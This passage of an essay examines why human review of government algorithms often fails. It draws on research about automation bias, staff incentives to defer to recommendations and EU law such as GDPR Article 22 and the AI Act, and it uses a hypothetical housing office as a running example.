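The Dutch model had human reviewers, and many governments treat such reviewers as the main protection against bad algorithms. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that nearly all the evidence is against these policies.

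People tend to defer to automated advice and check less carefully for themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it persists even after training and instructions to verify the advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. In several studies, explaining the advice led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

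American judges often override risk scores, but mostly to detain people whom the tool would have released. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

Newer experiments support part of this. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone. A second had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Although the researchers warned the third group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate, that group followed the advice as often as the second did.

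That rate was 55%, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Tossing a coin between two applicants would match the advice about half the time, so these professionals weren't deferring to it much. But they were no more likely to reject discriminatory advice than fair advice. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study for the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

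Practice may not make people much better at disregarding poor recommendations. The researchers who ran one experiment report in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* that people did not learn to do this over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Research on a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. The tool scores reports of possible neglect, and staff decide which ones to investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) found that the tool alone would have produced a larger racial disparity than the staff did when using it. It is unclear which was more accurate, because the tool alone was 4.5% more accurate than the staff in one analysis and 2% less accurate in another.

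The evidence from courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with small falls in both imprisonment and reoffending. It also describes a group of judges who did better than the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they used information the algorithm didn't have.

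A housing officer may notice something the score leaves out if she can ring the tenant or look at the boiler, but she has little to add if she sees only the message and the assistant's recommendation. The office also has to choose which cases she reviews. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on this choice, as well as on the reviewers' competence. If the assistant passes on only the cases where its confidence is low, no reviewer will see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

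### When staff have to justify disagreement

Reviewers also respond to how their employer judges them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models staff who face an audit or a backlash if they depart from a recommendation, and shows that this risk makes them more likely to follow it.

Suppose a housing officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant was wrong to close a case. If she gets the same blame for any mistake, she should reopen it. But if she gets three times as much blame for a mistake made against the assistant's advice, her expected blame is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 if she reopens the case and 0.7 if she leaves it closed. She leaves it closed, although she believes the assistant is probably wrong. Staff at naviHealth reportedly had to keep stays within 1% of nH Predict's projection, and that target would push them the same way.

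Staff also need time to disagree with the assistant. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a study of homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis, treats departures from the standard rule as something staff have to ration under heavy caseloads and scarce resources. An officer with 80 cases a day may agree with the assistant every time because agreeing takes one click.

Rewarding disagreement would not fix this. Some regulators take very high agreement as a sign that staff are rubber-stamping, but a minimum override rate would become another proxy objective. Staff could meet it by overturning cases where nothing was at stake. Green adds that if an agency trusts an algorithm only when people override it often, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. The housing office would do better to check a random sample of each officer's decisions against the condition of the flats, and to ignore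 how often the officer agreed with the assistant.

Somebody also has to be able to change the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that naming a manager as responsible achieves nothing if the manager neither understands the system nor has the power to change it. Green thinks human review often has the same problem, because it moves blame from the leaders who chose an algorithm to front-line staff with little power over it.

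### Why few appeals are not good news

Suppose the assistant wrongly closes 100 cases, and 60 of the tenants understand that they can appeal. Half of those 60 think it is worth trying, and two-thirds of those who try complete the form, so the office receives 20 appeals. Even if the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 80 tenants still have a broken boiler, and the office can report that 80% of its decisions went unchallenged.

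Green makes the same point about the legal right to human review. People have to invoke the right themselves after they have been harmed, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to do so.

Welingelichte Kringen draws the opposite conclusion about the Dutch mother who received letters asking for proof. She did not object and repaid the money over eight years, so, according to the article, she apparently found it reasonable. Perhaps she did, and the court found the recovery lawful, but people also repay debts they consider unjust if they think nobody will listen to their objections.

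The office can find out by reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged. It also shouldn't hold a rise in appeals against staff who have made appealing easier.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, the person has explicitly agreed to them or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In the third, the law must include suitable safeguards.

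The article's weak point is the word "solely". Green warns that an institution could avoid the article by having somebody click "approve", although regulators have said that a token gesture doesn't count.

A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored them. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An institution therefore can't assume that Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying because the score comes from one organisation and the refusal from another.

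An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrets must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

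The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public bodies use to decide who can receive essential benefits. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in them.

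The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably do little for anyone before then.

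Article 22 and the two rulings protect one person at a time. They could help the tenant whose photograph went missing, but they don't by themselves require the office to look for the other 131. The Netherlands has developed a discrimination test that examines public bodies more broadly, but IamExpat reports that it will remain voluntary.

### Revising, replacing or abandoning the measure

If appeals and inspections keep turning up failures, the office has to decide what to do with the measure itself.

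| What the office finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The measure is sound apart from one fault it can identify, such as the upload form | Revise it and reopen the affected cases |
| The measure no longer follows the goal, but a better one is available | Replace it |
| No available measure is good enough to decide individual cases | Stop scoring people and use a simple rule, a queue or a person's judgement |

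A new measure needs the same testing as the old one, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on updating a proxy guarantees improvement only under conditions that an office may not meet.

People disagree most about when to stop scoring. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan criticise the use of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They examine eight prominent systems and describe seven faults that tend to recur. Some have already come up, such as predicting a stand-in for what matters and ignoring how people will react. Another is that a correct prediction may still lead to a bad decision. For example, a model's prediction that a defendant is likely to miss his court date may be correct, but a text message reminder the day before would get him there.

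They also argue that proper appeals undermine the reason for buying such a system. An institution usually buys one to save staff time, and reviewing cases properly uses up that time again. They think developers should have to answer these objections before anyone treats the system as legitimate.

The opposing case starts with how well officials decide without an algorithm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a model's predictions with judges' decisions in New York City bail hearings, which determine which defendants can go home before trial. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated most likely to miss court. In a simulation, using the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. It could have reduced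 racial disparities at the same time.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses these results to argue that algorithms can correct a bias in judges, who put too much weight on the current charge. He also values algorithms for their consistency. Judges differ from one another, and one judge may treat similar cases differently on different days. Sunstein and his co-authors call this variation noise, and a fixed algorithm doesn't have it.

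This argument fits bail unusually well because New York judges were supposed to consider whether the defendant would come back to court, and the records show whether each released defendant did. A benefits office that looks for fraud has no comparable record of outcomes, since its records show only whom it investigated and what it decided. The New York figures also come from a simulation in which the model decides alone, whereas real judges override it.

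Consistency also makes errors harder to get around. If each housing officer wrongly refuses one request in ten, independently of the others, a tenant who tries two officers has only a 1% chance that both will refuse her. But if the assistant misreads her request, it will misread the same request every time.

Neither side settles the question for every institution. An office that abandons a score still has to make decisions, and its staff may make worse ones. But it should also compare the assistant with a simple rule, such as putting flats without heating first. That rule is as consistent as any algorithm, and a tenant can check whether the office has followed it. The housing office should keep scoring individual requests only if that leaves fewer people cold than either unaided staff or the simple rule would. It can test this on the tenants it left on the old service.

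### Who gains from keeping a failed measure

The housing office will have to revisit the decision, because tenants, buildings and software all change. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that aligning AI with people's values is a continuing task for institutions, not a problem engineers can solve once. A system can have the wrong objective, be too opaque for anyone to check, or serve the wrong people, and fixing one of these problems may make another worse. For instance, if the housing office gives more groups a say in the target, the target will be harder to write down.

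LaCroix uses "shareholders" for everyone involved in making, running or profiting from a system, including regulators and users, and "stakeholders" for everyone it affects. The two groups overlap, but he expects the worst failures where they don't. He also doubts that a fair procedure is enough, because people can agree on how to choose a target and still end up with a poor proxy that nobody can inspect.

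The paper is conceptual and offers no rule for deciding whose interests should win. It also claims that when goals are complex enough, it is impossible in principle to measure how far a system is misaligned. That may be true of everything a tenant values, but the office can act without a complete measurement, because a flat at 14 degrees is reason enough to doubt a harmony score of 90.

The people who gain from a failed measure often have more influence over its future than the people it harms. The company that sells the assistant wants its contract renewed, and a director who has reported a rising score for three years would have to explain why it meant nothing. In Australia, Robodebt's false debts counted as savings until somebody disputed them. Amnesty International saw a similar incentive in the Netherlands, where the tax office had to show that its fight against fraud covered its own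 costs.

Green would make institutions justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that any human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It notes that one public body may both justify a system and scrutinise it. At the housing office, the director could justify the assistant and the tenants' panel could scrutinise it.

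Approval before launch can't cover what happens afterwards, so the office should also give the approval an end date. If permission to use the score expires every April unless the tenants' panel renews it, the director has to show that the score still helps to keep homes warm, instead of the ten tenants without heating having to prove that it doesn't.
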